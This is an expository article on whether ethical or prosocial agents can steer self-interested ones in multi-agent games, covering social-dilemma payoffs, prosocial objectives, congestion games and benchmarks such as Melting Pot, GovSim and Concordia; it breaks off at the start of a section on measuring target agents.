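# Can ethical agents steer self-interested ones? Tests in cooperative and competitive multi-agent environments

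## The question, the agents and the games

Researchers who study groups of artificial agents sometimes place one agent that looks after the others' interests among self-interested agents and measure whether the others change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, did this with ten agents and a shared pool. Each agent starts with 10 tokens and decides every round what share of its holdings to contribute. The experimenters triple the pool and divide it equally among all ten, including any that contributed nothing. In some groups, one of the ten is a simple program that contributes everything it has every round, regardless of what the others do. The experimenters test whether the other nine, which run on a large language model, contribute more than they would without the program.

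The general question is whether an ethical agent can steer self-interested ones. An ethical agent is built to weigh the welfare of others or to follow a moral rule. Its targets are the unmodified agents it might influence. Steering means causing a change in the targets' own behaviour, compared with the same setting without the ethical agent.

The question arises because agents from different makers meet, and no single party can retrain them all. A firm can adjust the agent it sends into a negotiation, but it has no access to the other party's agent. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish a "vertical" problem, making a machine do what its owner intends, from a "horizontal" one, getting several parties with different preferences to cooperate. Research on the horizontal problem takes those preferences as given. Most work on AI alignment is vertical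 and deals with one model and one user, as Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a small horizontal problem. Five models from five developers each controlled one agent in a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The team collected more apples than every single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude's own return was far lower than in the all-Claude team. In a second game, where apples grow back only if agents leave some on the trees, Claude soon stopped holding back because the others ate the apples it left. The river game suggests that a lone cooperator can raise welfare (the sum of all agents' payoffs) without steering anybody, since the team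 did well even though two agents still did almost no cleaning.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

Turocy and von Stengel's *Game Theory* (2003) defines a payoff as a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player, for whatever reason. Experimenters often use the word more narrowly, for the points that an agent itself collects. The narrow sense is more useful here because it lets an ethical agent and a self-interested agent have the same payoffs but different objectives, where an objective is whatever the agent tries to maximise.

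In each of the three classic games in the table, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are the ones Chang and colleagues used. The first number in each pair is the agent's own payoff and the second is the other agent's.

| Own move, other's move | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0, 3 | 2, 7 |
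| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best reply is the action that earns it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, which yields 5 instead of 3, and the best reply to a defector is also to defect, which yields 1 instead of 0. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning that it yields more than any alternative whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every agent is playing its best reply, so none can gain by changing its action alone. The only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3.

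In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter's best reply is to match the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. Each driver's best reply is the opposite of the other's move, so the equilibria (leaving randomised choices aside) are the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

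All three games are social dilemmas: each agent can gain by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give exact conditions. Write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Then a social dilemma requires

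- R > P and R > S;
- 2R > T + S, so that two agents cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- greed (T > R), or fear (P > S), or both.

According to *Fairness over Equality* (2026), greed alone gives Chicken, fear alone gives the Stag Hunt, and the two together give the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chang and colleagues describe the Prisoner's Dilemma as a dilemma of greed, but their payoffs also include fear, since an agent whose partner defects does better by defecting too. The difference matters for steering because a dependable partner gives an agent that defects out of fear a reason to stop, but gives one that defects out of greed someone to exploit.

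That reasoning applies to a game played once. In a repeated game, the same agents can react to earlier rounds, so cooperation may be the better choice even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that, as Turocy and von Stengel put it, the fear of future punishment outweighs the gain from defecting today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in 1950, and John Nash, commenting on their draft, distinguished games with a fixed last round from games without one. A known last round undermines cooperation because defection is dominant in that round, so cooperating in the round before it brings no reward, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Hu and colleagues accordingly told some groups that the game would last exactly ten rounds and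 others that it would go on indefinitely.

### The public goods game

The shared pool of the opening example is a public goods game, the usual way to extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. There are N agents. Each starts the round with e tokens, and agent i gives c_i of them to the pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by r and splits it equally, which leaves agent i with

π_i = e − c_i + (r/N) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N).

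With N = 10, e = 10 and r = 3, a token in the pool becomes 3 tokens for the group, of which the giver gets back 0.3. Giving therefore costs the giver 0.7 per token and earns the other nine 2.7 between them. The dilemma needs r above 1, or giving would not help the group, and r below N, or giving would pay for itself. If every agent either gives all 10 tokens or keeps them, one round comes out like this:

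| Agents that give everything | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 100 |
| One | 3 | 13 | 120 |
| Nine | 27 | 37 | 280 |
| Ten | 30 | – | 300 |

Giving lowers an agent's payoff from 10 tokens to 3 when all the others keep, and from 37 to 30 when all the others give. The loss is 7 either way, so in a single round one committed giver doesn't change the incentives of the other nine. It makes each of them 3 tokens richer, but keeping remains the dominant action. If they do start to give, the reason must be what they expect from later rounds or some motive besides their own tokens.

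In Hu and colleagues' version, holdings carry over between rounds, so a token contributed early also enriches the other nine agents, who may put part of it into later pools. If all nine always gave everything, a token contributed by the tenth agent in the second-to-last round would bring it 1.11 tokens by the end, against 1 for keeping it. If one of the nine is a program that always gives and the other eight keep everything, the return never exceeds 0.43, so keeping remains the better choice. Other experimenters avoid this carry-over by handing out fresh tokens each round. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), each agent receives 20 tokens per round and the multiplier is 5, so a contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group as a whole.

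The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes group problems in which a player's best choice depends on how many others cooperate. In a many-player Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better choice once enough others do it, while in many-player Chicken it is better only while few others do. A committed cooperator in these games can therefore change what is best for the other players.

### Cooperative, mixed-motive and competitive environments

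Dafoe and colleagues arrange games by how far the agents' interests agree. In a cooperative environment, the agents have purely common interests, so whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too. A self-interested agent there is already willing to help, and it fails only through ignorance or poor coordination. In a competitive environment, the payoffs are constant-sum, meaning they add up to the same total in every outcome. When two agents divide 10 points, for example, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Games between these two extremes are mixed-motive, including all the games above.

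Pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two moves each if we count only how each player ranks the outcomes, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of the three a reason to work together, even if only against the other one. Machine learning nevertheless earned much of its reputation in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker.

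How competitive a game looks is a poor guide to its category. In Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues designed, two agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of the game with a beam. Both do better if neither fires, and when the researchers calculated the payoffs of peaceful and aggressive play, they found a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Learning agents and language-model agents

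A learning agent starts by acting more or less at random and improves through reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it receives. In the version that Leibo and colleagues used, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it just received, max Q(s′, a′) is its best estimate for the new situation s′, and γ (0.99 by default) gives later rewards less weight. The rule has no term for other agents, so the learner treats them as part of its environment, and an ethical agent can influence it only by changing what it observes or what its actions earn. The agents usually move about in small grid worlds that have no "cooperate" action, so Leibo and colleagues apply the words cooperate and defect to whole policies, which are the rules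 agents use to turn observations into actions.

A language-model agent bases its decisions on a written prompt. Its underlying model usually stays fixed during the game, and the agent receives information about past rounds only as text. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* contains the rules of the public goods game and ends with a request for a whole number from 0 to 20 and a reason of at most 12 words. Guo and colleagues gave each agent more information: an 11-by-11 view of the map, a record of what it had found out, and its own notes to itself. They withheld the other agents' prompts and scores. A language-model agent can respond to an example after a single round, whereas a reinforcement learner may need millions of steps. It can also respond to argument if the experimenters allow messages.

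A language-model agent's goals are harder to identify than a learning agent's, so experimenters have to check whether it is self-interested. A learning agent is trained only to pursue its reward, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on habits from its earlier training and on the wording of the prompt. The public goods prompt just described includes the remark that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high, while the standard prompt of Chang and colleagues begins by telling the agent that it is a competitive game player. Models also differ under identical wording. In the single round among strangers that ended Hu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave generously and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

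### What makes an agent ethical

Ethical agents come in two main varieties. A prosocial agent has other agents' payoffs in its objective, for example by maximising

u_i = π_i + w × (the sum of the other agents' payoffs),

where the weight w says how much the others count. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) varies the level of altruism in this spirit among agents in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game that Guo and colleagues later extended. With w = 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent maximises the total, which is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one side cooperates and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperation is now its dominant action. Its partner's payoffs are exactly what they were, though, and so is its partner's best reply. The other variety of ethical agent follows a moral rule without adding up anybody's payoff. The program that always gives everything is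 about the simplest case.

A self-interested agent pursues only its own payoff. A self-preserving agent is a self-interested agent whose payoff is its own survival in the environment, such as one that must keep finding food to avoid being removed permanently. The agents in Gathering are not self-preserving, because they score only by collecting apples. Two hits from the beam remove an agent temporarily, but it loses only the apples it would have collected in that time.

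These labels describe an agent's objectives, and behavior alone can mislead us about those. A self-interested agent will cooperate as long as it benefits from doing so. Claude kept cleaning the river in a game that scored each agent only on its own apples, but its moves don't show whether it did so for the others' sake or because it wanted a clean river.

Prompts can also blur the labels. Chang and colleagues tell their "benevolent" agent to value the well-being of others, but also tell it that its goal is to win. Taken literally, winning means finishing ahead of the others, which differs from collecting many points. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma care only about the difference between their scores, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are each worth 0, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 to the defector and −5 to the cooperator. The game becomes constant-sum. The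 Stag Hunt does too, and defection becomes its dominant strategy.

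## What cooperative, mixed and competitive payoffs allow

In a game played once, an ethical agent cannot change its partner's payoffs, only what the partner expects it to do. Whether that is enough to steer the partner depends on how the partner's best reply changes with those expectations, which differs sharply across the three classic games.

### What a reliable cooperator changes

Let p be the probability that a self-interested agent assigns to its partner cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 4p. Defecting earns 3 if the partner cooperates and 2 if it doesn't, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Cooperating is therefore a best reply when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. The same steps give the other two rows.

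| Game | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Cooperation is a best reply if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3p | 1 + 4p | never |
| Stag Hunt | 4p | 2 + p | p ≥ 2/3 |
| Chicken | 2 + 4p | 7p | p ≤ 2/3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting has an expected payoff 1 + p higher than cooperating, where p is the probability that the partner cooperates. Even if the partner is certain to cooperate, defecting is still the best reply, and its advantage is 2 rather than the 1 it would be against a certain defector. Repeating the game can change the best reply, but nothing within a single round does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call such a game a strict social dilemma because defection is the better choice whatever the others do. They class the Stag Hunt and Chicken as partial dilemmas, in which defection is better only against some choices of the others.

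A reliable cooperator is most useful in the Stag Hunt, provided that its partner expects it to cooperate. A partner that puts the chance of cooperation at 60% expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it defects even if the ethical agent would have cooperated every time. The partner's estimate must exceed 2/3 before cooperating is the better choice, because an agent that hunts alone gets 2 less than if it had stayed safe, while an agent that fails to join a willing hunter gets only 1 less than if it had joined. Once the partner is convinced, both earn 4 and the ethical agent gives up nothing.

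In Chicken, a self-interested driver exploits a known cooperator by driving straight on, which earns 7 and leaves the cooperator with 2. Two self-interested drivers who know nothing about each other might instead randomise, in equilibrium each swerving two times in three and earning about 4.67 on average. Replacing one of them with a driver who always swerves makes the other stop swerving altogether, and their combined payoff falls slightly, from 9.33 to 9. A self-interested driver does swerve when the other driver is certain to go straight.

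Something similar happens in groups that share a resource. Suppose ten agents graze one pasture, each decides how much to take, and each unit taken is worth 1 minus the total taken. Ten self-interested agents settle at about 0.091 each, or 0.909 together. If one of them takes nothing, the other nine settle at 0.1 each, or 0.9 together. They take nine tenths of what the ethical agent left, much as the other models in Guo and colleagues' experiment ate the apples that Claude had spared. Welfare rises from 0.083 to 0.09, but the targets behave slightly worse.

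### How much an agent has to care

These calculations treat the ethical agent as a fixed rule. A prosocial agent chooses, and its choice depends on how heavily it weighs the others. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use the objective

V = u + λW,

where u is the agent's own payoff, W is welfare and λ is zero or more. Since W already includes the agent's own payoff, the others always count for less than the agent itself. With λ = 1, another agent's point is worth half as much as its own, and the two approach equality only as λ grows without limit.

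In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives V = 3 + 6λ and defecting gives V = 5 + 5λ, so the agent cooperates only if λ is at least 2. Against a defector, cooperating gives V = 5λ and defecting gives V = 1 + 2λ, so λ = 1/3 is enough.

When λ is between 1/3 and 2, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. This happens because the agent gives up only 1 point by cooperating with a defector, who gains 4, but gives up 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator, who gains 3. With λ = 1, the agent values mutual cooperation at 9, cooperating alone at 5, defecting alone at 10 and mutual defection at 3, which is the ranking of Chicken. A partner that could observe this pattern would learn to defect, since defecting against such an agent earns it 5 points and cooperating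 earns it 0. Moderate concern for others can therefore be worse for steering than none.

The odd range depends on the payoffs. Willis and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting always gains an agent 1 point and cooperating always gives its partner 3. The threshold in that game is λ = 1/2 against either kind of partner.

Apt and Schäfer define a game's selfishness level as the smallest λ that, when every agent has it, makes some welfare-maximizing outcome a Nash equilibrium. When only one outcome maximizes welfare, the agent whose gain from deviating is largest relative to the group's loss sets the level. The last two rows of the table apply their result for public goods games to a single round of Hu and colleagues' game (ten agents, multiplier 3) and to the version in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (multiplier 5).

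| Game | Deviator's gain | Group's loss | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | none | 5 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Public goods, multiplier 3 (per token) | 0.7 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Public goods, multiplier 5 (per token) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |

By this measure, the usual public goods games are much easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma, and raising the multiplier makes them even easier. Results from one set of payoffs therefore may not hold for another.

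The measure has two drawbacks for steering. It assumes that all agents have the same λ, whereas a prosocial agent among unmodified targets changes only its own V. It also requires only that the best outcome be one of the equilibria, so the Stag Hunt scores 0 even though self-interested agents can remain at mutual defection indefinitely.

Some games, including the tragedy of the commons and price or quantity competition between firms, have an infinite selfishness level. In the pasture example, welfare is highest when the agents take a total of 0.5. An agent that takes slightly more than its share at that point still gains, while the group's welfare barely falls, so no finite λ makes the exact optimum stable. Still, if all ten agents have λ = 1, they take a total of 0.645 and reach 92% of the highest possible welfare, compared with 33% for self-interested agents.

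In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, prosociality lowers how confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt before it hunts too. If the partner defects, hunting lowers total welfare from 4 to 3, so an agent that is certain its partner will defect also defects, however large its λ. Otherwise, it hunts once the probability p that its partner will hunt reaches (2 + λ)/(3 + 6λ). This threshold is 2/3 for a self-interested agent, 1/3 with λ = 1, and close to 1/6 when λ is very large. An agent would hunt regardless of what it expects only if it valued its partner's payoff at least twice as much as its own.

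### Where weighing others changes nothing

The objective V matters only when agents' interests partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines the cooperative setting as one in which all agents share a single reward. With N agents, V is then the agent's own payoff multiplied by 1 + λN, so caring more about the others does not change the agent's choices.

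In a constant-sum game, welfare is a fixed number K whatever the players do. V = u + λK therefore adds the same amount to every outcome, and a prosocial agent makes the same choices as a self-interested one. Apt and Schäfer assign a selfishness level of 0 to constant-sum games that have an equilibrium. In other games a 0 indicates that cooperation is easy, but here it reflects the fact that no outcome has a higher total than any other. An agent that valued the other side's points more than its own would choose differently, but it would be trying to lose.

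If outcomes are judged by their total payoff, "ethical" in such a game can refer only to limits on an agent's methods, such as refusing to deceive its opponent. How much a limit disadvantages the agent depends on how strict it is. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. A player that never lies about its coin can keep silent, choose at random and break even on average. If it had to announce its choice truthfully beforehand, it would lose every round to an opponent who believed it.

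### One prosocial learner in a Stag Hunt

A single prosocial agent thus has the best prospects in the Stag Hunt. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) was an early test of this with reinforcement learners. In the basic game, two agents earn 2 each if both hunt, a forager always earns 1, and an agent that hunts alone earns g, which the experimenters varied. Prosocial agents gave equal weight to their partner's reward and their own. The experimenters compared where pairs with zero, one or two prosocial agents ended up after training.

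In the theory behind the experiment, each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses its best reply, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, both hunt and grow more confident, so the pair ends up hunting. If both start below, the pair ends up foraging. Otherwise the outcome depends on which agent adjusts faster. With g = −1, a self-interested agent's threshold is again 2/3, and equal concern for the partner halves it to 1/3. If each initial belief is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, two self-interested agents are sure to end up hunting in 1 case out of 9 and foraging in 4 out of 9. Making one of them prosocial changes both figures to 2 out of 9. The other agent keeps its threshold of 2/3 but sees more hunting and revises its belief.

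In the experiment, making one agent prosocial helped the pair almost as much as making both prosocial, though it didn't guarantee success. This counts as steering because the partner kept its own reward and still learned to hunt more often. The prosocial agent also ended up with more points of its own on average. Willis and colleagues object to prosocial rewards in general because independent, self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt them. That objection holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a Stag Hunt the extra points give agents a reason.

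Larger groups were harder to influence. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action for all its neighbours and could receive the average payoff. On a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all the agents were connected to each other, a single agent had little influence. The threshold explains this difference, because an agent at the edge of the star has only the centre as a neighbour. An agent in the full network has four neighbours, and with g = −1 it needs three of them to hunt before hunting is the better choice.

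Prosociality failed altogether in a weak-link game, in which five agents each chose an effort from 0 to 5 and the lowest effort determined everyone's reward. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial and the rewards for joint effort were high. If the other four make no effort, one agent's effort lowers its own payoff and helps nobody, so concern for the others gives it no reason to start.

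The researchers also used grid worlds in which agents had to discover hunting for themselves. In Harvest, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial helped, because agents moving at random often found mature plants and a partner could easily learn to wait. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent, which tended to run into it alone early in training. Even a prosocial agent therefore learned to avoid the stag, and making only one agent prosocial achieved little.

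These small networks learned from scratch alongside their partners, so the results concern targets that are still learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise playing selfishly against a partner that doesn't adapt enough. Later researchers mostly changed the preferences of whole populations. Willis and colleagues describe work by McKee and colleagues, who trained populations with equal or differing degrees of prosociality and found some evidence that the mixed ones shared payoffs more evenly. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) applied the λ objective to language-model agents and found higher collective gains in shared-resource simulations. But they gave all agents in their theory the same λ, and they warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify each other's cooperativeness.

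### When altruism makes things worse

In the three classic games and the public goods games, a group in which everyone cares enough about the others can at least sustain the best outcome. Traffic shows that it may also sustain a bad one. In an atomic congestion game, a finite number of drivers choose routes, and each road becomes slower as more of them use it. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. As Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, report, Caragiannis and colleagues calculated it for drivers who put weight 1 − a on their own cost and weight a on the total. When costs rise linearly with traffic, the worst case is

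(5 + 4a)/(2 + a),

which is 2.5 for purely self-interested drivers and 3 for fully altruistic ones.

A small example reproduces the effect. Two drivers each have a direct road, which takes 1 minute per car on it. Each also has a detour, which follows the *other* driver's direct road and then a private lane that takes 1.5 minutes. If both go direct, they need 2 minutes in total. If both take the detour, each needs 2.5 minutes, or 5 in total. A self-interested driver on the detour switches back to its direct road, where it meets the other car and needs 2 minutes instead of 2.5. The direct road is its best choice whatever the other driver does. A fully altruistic driver stays on the detour, because switching would save it half a minute but delay the other driver by a whole minute, raising the total to 5.5. Two altruists can therefore both stay on their detours. If the private lane takes 2 minutes,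 the total travel time in this bad equilibrium is exactly three times the optimum.

Chen and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms. A change of route can affect many other drivers, so a driver who cares about them is more reluctant to change, and more outcomes become stable. Some of these additional stable outcomes are good. For the best equilibrium, Chen and colleagues' bound on the ratio improves from 2 to 1 as altruism increases. In the example, a single self-interested driver would break up the bad outcome, because once it returned to its own road, the altruist would do best to return to its own road too.

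This result has limited scope. Huang and colleagues point out that atomic congestion games aren't social dilemmas, since no action is the cooperative one regardless of what others do. Altruism helps when every driver picks a single road from the same set. The price of anarchy then falls from 4/3 to 1 as all drivers become more altruistic, and it is 1.2 when half of them are fully altruistic and half fully self-interested. Milchtaich's *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (2021) adds that the price of anarchy is a maximum over a family of games, and different games may supply that maximum at different levels of altruism, so a higher figure for altruists doesn't mean that altruism harms any particular road network. Altruism does make some networks worse, as the example with two drivers shows, but Milchtaich finds that more altruism never lowers welfare in very large populations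 where nobody has a noticeable effect alone.

That reassurance assumes that everybody is equally altruistic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied mixtures of altruistic and selfish drivers in equally large populations, with benevolent self-driving cars among human commuters as the motivating case. In the worst case, adding altruists raises total congestion above what all-selfish traffic would produce. This worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it grows when delays rise more steeply with crowding. It disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero, so a few benevolent cars in a large city carry little risk of making traffic worse. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, later found conditions under which altruists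 in such a mixture always reduce congestion.

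## How a test is built and what counts as steering

A test of steering puts an ethical agent in a game with self-interested agents. It also needs a measurement of how the self-interested agents behave without the ethical agent, and enough controls to rule out other reasons for a change in their behaviour.

### Making the ethical agents

The simplest ethical agent is a fixed policy, such as the program that gives everything in Hu and colleagues' public goods game. Experimenters know in advance what it will do. Fixed policies are harder to write for grid worlds, which have no "cooperate" action. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues got reliable cooperators by changing the rules so that some agents could not pick apples where few were left (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, 2018).

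More often, researchers train the agent on a reward that includes a social term. The λ objective from the previous section is one example. Another is inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues took from behavioural economics:

U_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1)) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0).

Here r_i is the agent's own reward and the sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The weight α sets how much the agent dislikes earning less than others, and β how much it dislikes earning more. In a grid world agents collect rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which each reward counts for less over time.

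An inequity-averse agent can behave differently from one that cares about the total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, an agent with β = 0.5 and α = 0 values mutual cooperation at 3 and defecting against a cooperator at 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so it cooperates with a cooperator. Against a defector it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. This agent ranks the outcomes as in the Stag Hunt, whereas the λ = 1 agent ranked them as in Chicken. A partner that recognised the pattern would earn 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so this agent, unlike the λ = 1 agent, gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

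McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a third kind of term, social value orientation, which they borrowed from social psychology. It treats the division of rewards as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),
U_i = r_i − w × |θ* − θ|.

The target angle θ* is 0° for an individualistic agent, 45° for a prosocial one and 90° for an altruistic one. If an agent earns 1 while the others average 3, θ is about 72°. The social term depends only on the ratio, so it is the same for a 45° agent whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 10, and only the agent's own r_i differs. This may help explain why populations of 45° agents in Cleanup reached an average collective return of only 1.1, compared with −9.9 for individualistic populations and 563.8 for altruistic ones. An agent with a prosocial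 reward doesn't necessarily learn to act prosocially, so experimenters should watch their ethical agents play before using them to influence other agents. With θ* = 0° and w above zero, an agent loses utility whenever the others earn something, which is closer to spite than to self-interest. Setting w = 0 gives a better model of a selfish agent.

Recent work has changed what the social term adds up. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* replaces the sum of payoffs with the sum of their logarithms, because maximising a plain sum can leave one agent bearing all the costs. For two agents, the objective is

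u = log(own payoff) + a × log(partner's payoff),

and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once a ≥ (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). Logarithms need positive payoffs, so add 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives R = 4, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 2. The threshold is then log 1.5/log 4, or about 0.29. An agent that simply added a fraction of its partner's payoff to its own would need a fraction of 2/3. The difference arises because a logarithm falls steeply near zero, so exploiting a partner down to almost nothing looks very bad. If a lies between 0.29 and 0.63, the agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, like the inequity-averse agent above. One awkward feature is that the threshold depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 2 to every payoff instead of 1 raises it to 0.37, although a constant bonus makes no difference to a self-interested agent.

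All these terms require the agent to know the others' rewards, which is unrealistic when the others belong to a different company. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes that requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the same model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place, and uses that estimate in an ordinary social term. In Cleanup and in Escape Room, where somebody must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave, the best of these agents matched agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave apples to regrow, agents that saw the true rewards produced more in total, though nearly all the extra went to one agent. The agents still needed to see each other's observations and actions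 during training. If a target values different things from the ethical agent, the estimate will reflect the ethical agent's values, not the target's.

A sentence in the prompt is usually enough to make a language-model agent act ethically, at least at first. Fine-tuning builds the tendency into the model by continuing its training on examples of moral choices or with rewards for them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, accepts that both can help but doubts that an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff will keep working under stronger optimisation pressure. So in a test of steering, it is worth checking whether the ethical agent still acts ethically in the last round.

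### Choosing the environment

In a matrix game, the experimenter can compute exact best replies and use a simple score, the share of cooperative moves. The game is limited, though, because agents choose only how much to cooperate. In Cleanup and Harvest, they also choose where and when to cooperate.

In Hughes and colleagues' version of Cleanup, five agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows apple growth, which stops above a certain level. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until one cleans. An agent can't pick apples while it cleans, so each has a reason to leave the cleaning to others. The other game, Harvest, has no cleaning. An apple's chance of growing back at each step is 5% if at least three other apples remain nearby, 2% if two remain, 0.5% if one remains and zero if none do. If agents pick every apple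 in an area, none grow back there for the rest of the episode. In both games, agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the agent it hits.

Hughes and colleagues scored collective return, equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality), and sustainability (the average time at which agents collect their rewards). In Cleanup, they also counted the waste that agents removed. This count is the most useful of these measures for studying steering because experimenters can attribute each cleaned cell to one agent.

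Melting Pot is a collection of such games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with over 50 environments and 250 test scenarios. Each scenario combines an environment with a "background population" of trained bots. Researchers train their own agents, the "focal population", in the same environment without those bots, then place the two groups together. A scenario is in resident mode when focal agents outnumber the bots and in visitor mode when the bots outnumber them. The score is the average return of the focal agents.

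A lone ethical agent among strangers resembles a visitor in Melting Pot, but the benchmark's score measures how well the visitor does. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the background population's return, as a clue to how the agents might affect people. Even this wouldn't establish steering, since a visitor that cleans the river raises the other agents' return whether or not they change their behavior. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) states that the scenarios allow no learning at test time, so a background bot can react to a visitor only in ways it has already learned.

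GovSim is the best-known shared-resource test for language-model agents. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated and extended it. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends; otherwise a run lasts 12 months. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent, so each agent can sustainably catch at most 120 tons over the year. GovSim scores how long the lake lasts, how much the agents catch, how equally they share the catch, and how often they take more than the sustainable amount.

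Concordia, a simulator from Google DeepMind, relies even less on fixed rules. Agents describe the actions they attempt in writing, and a language model acting as game master determines the outcome. A 2024 contest scored entrants' agents in Concordia on their own returns among unfamiliar partners, much as Melting Pot does in grid worlds. This freedom makes the scenarios more lifelike, but it also makes an agent's best reply very hard to calculate. Without that calculation, an experimenter can't easily tell whether a target acted against its interests.

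### Measuring the targets alone

Researchers next need to know how the targets behave without the ethical agent. Reinforcement learners trained only on their own reward usually do badly. In Cleanup, for example, the individualistic populations from 2020 earned nothing overall. Language models are much less predictable.

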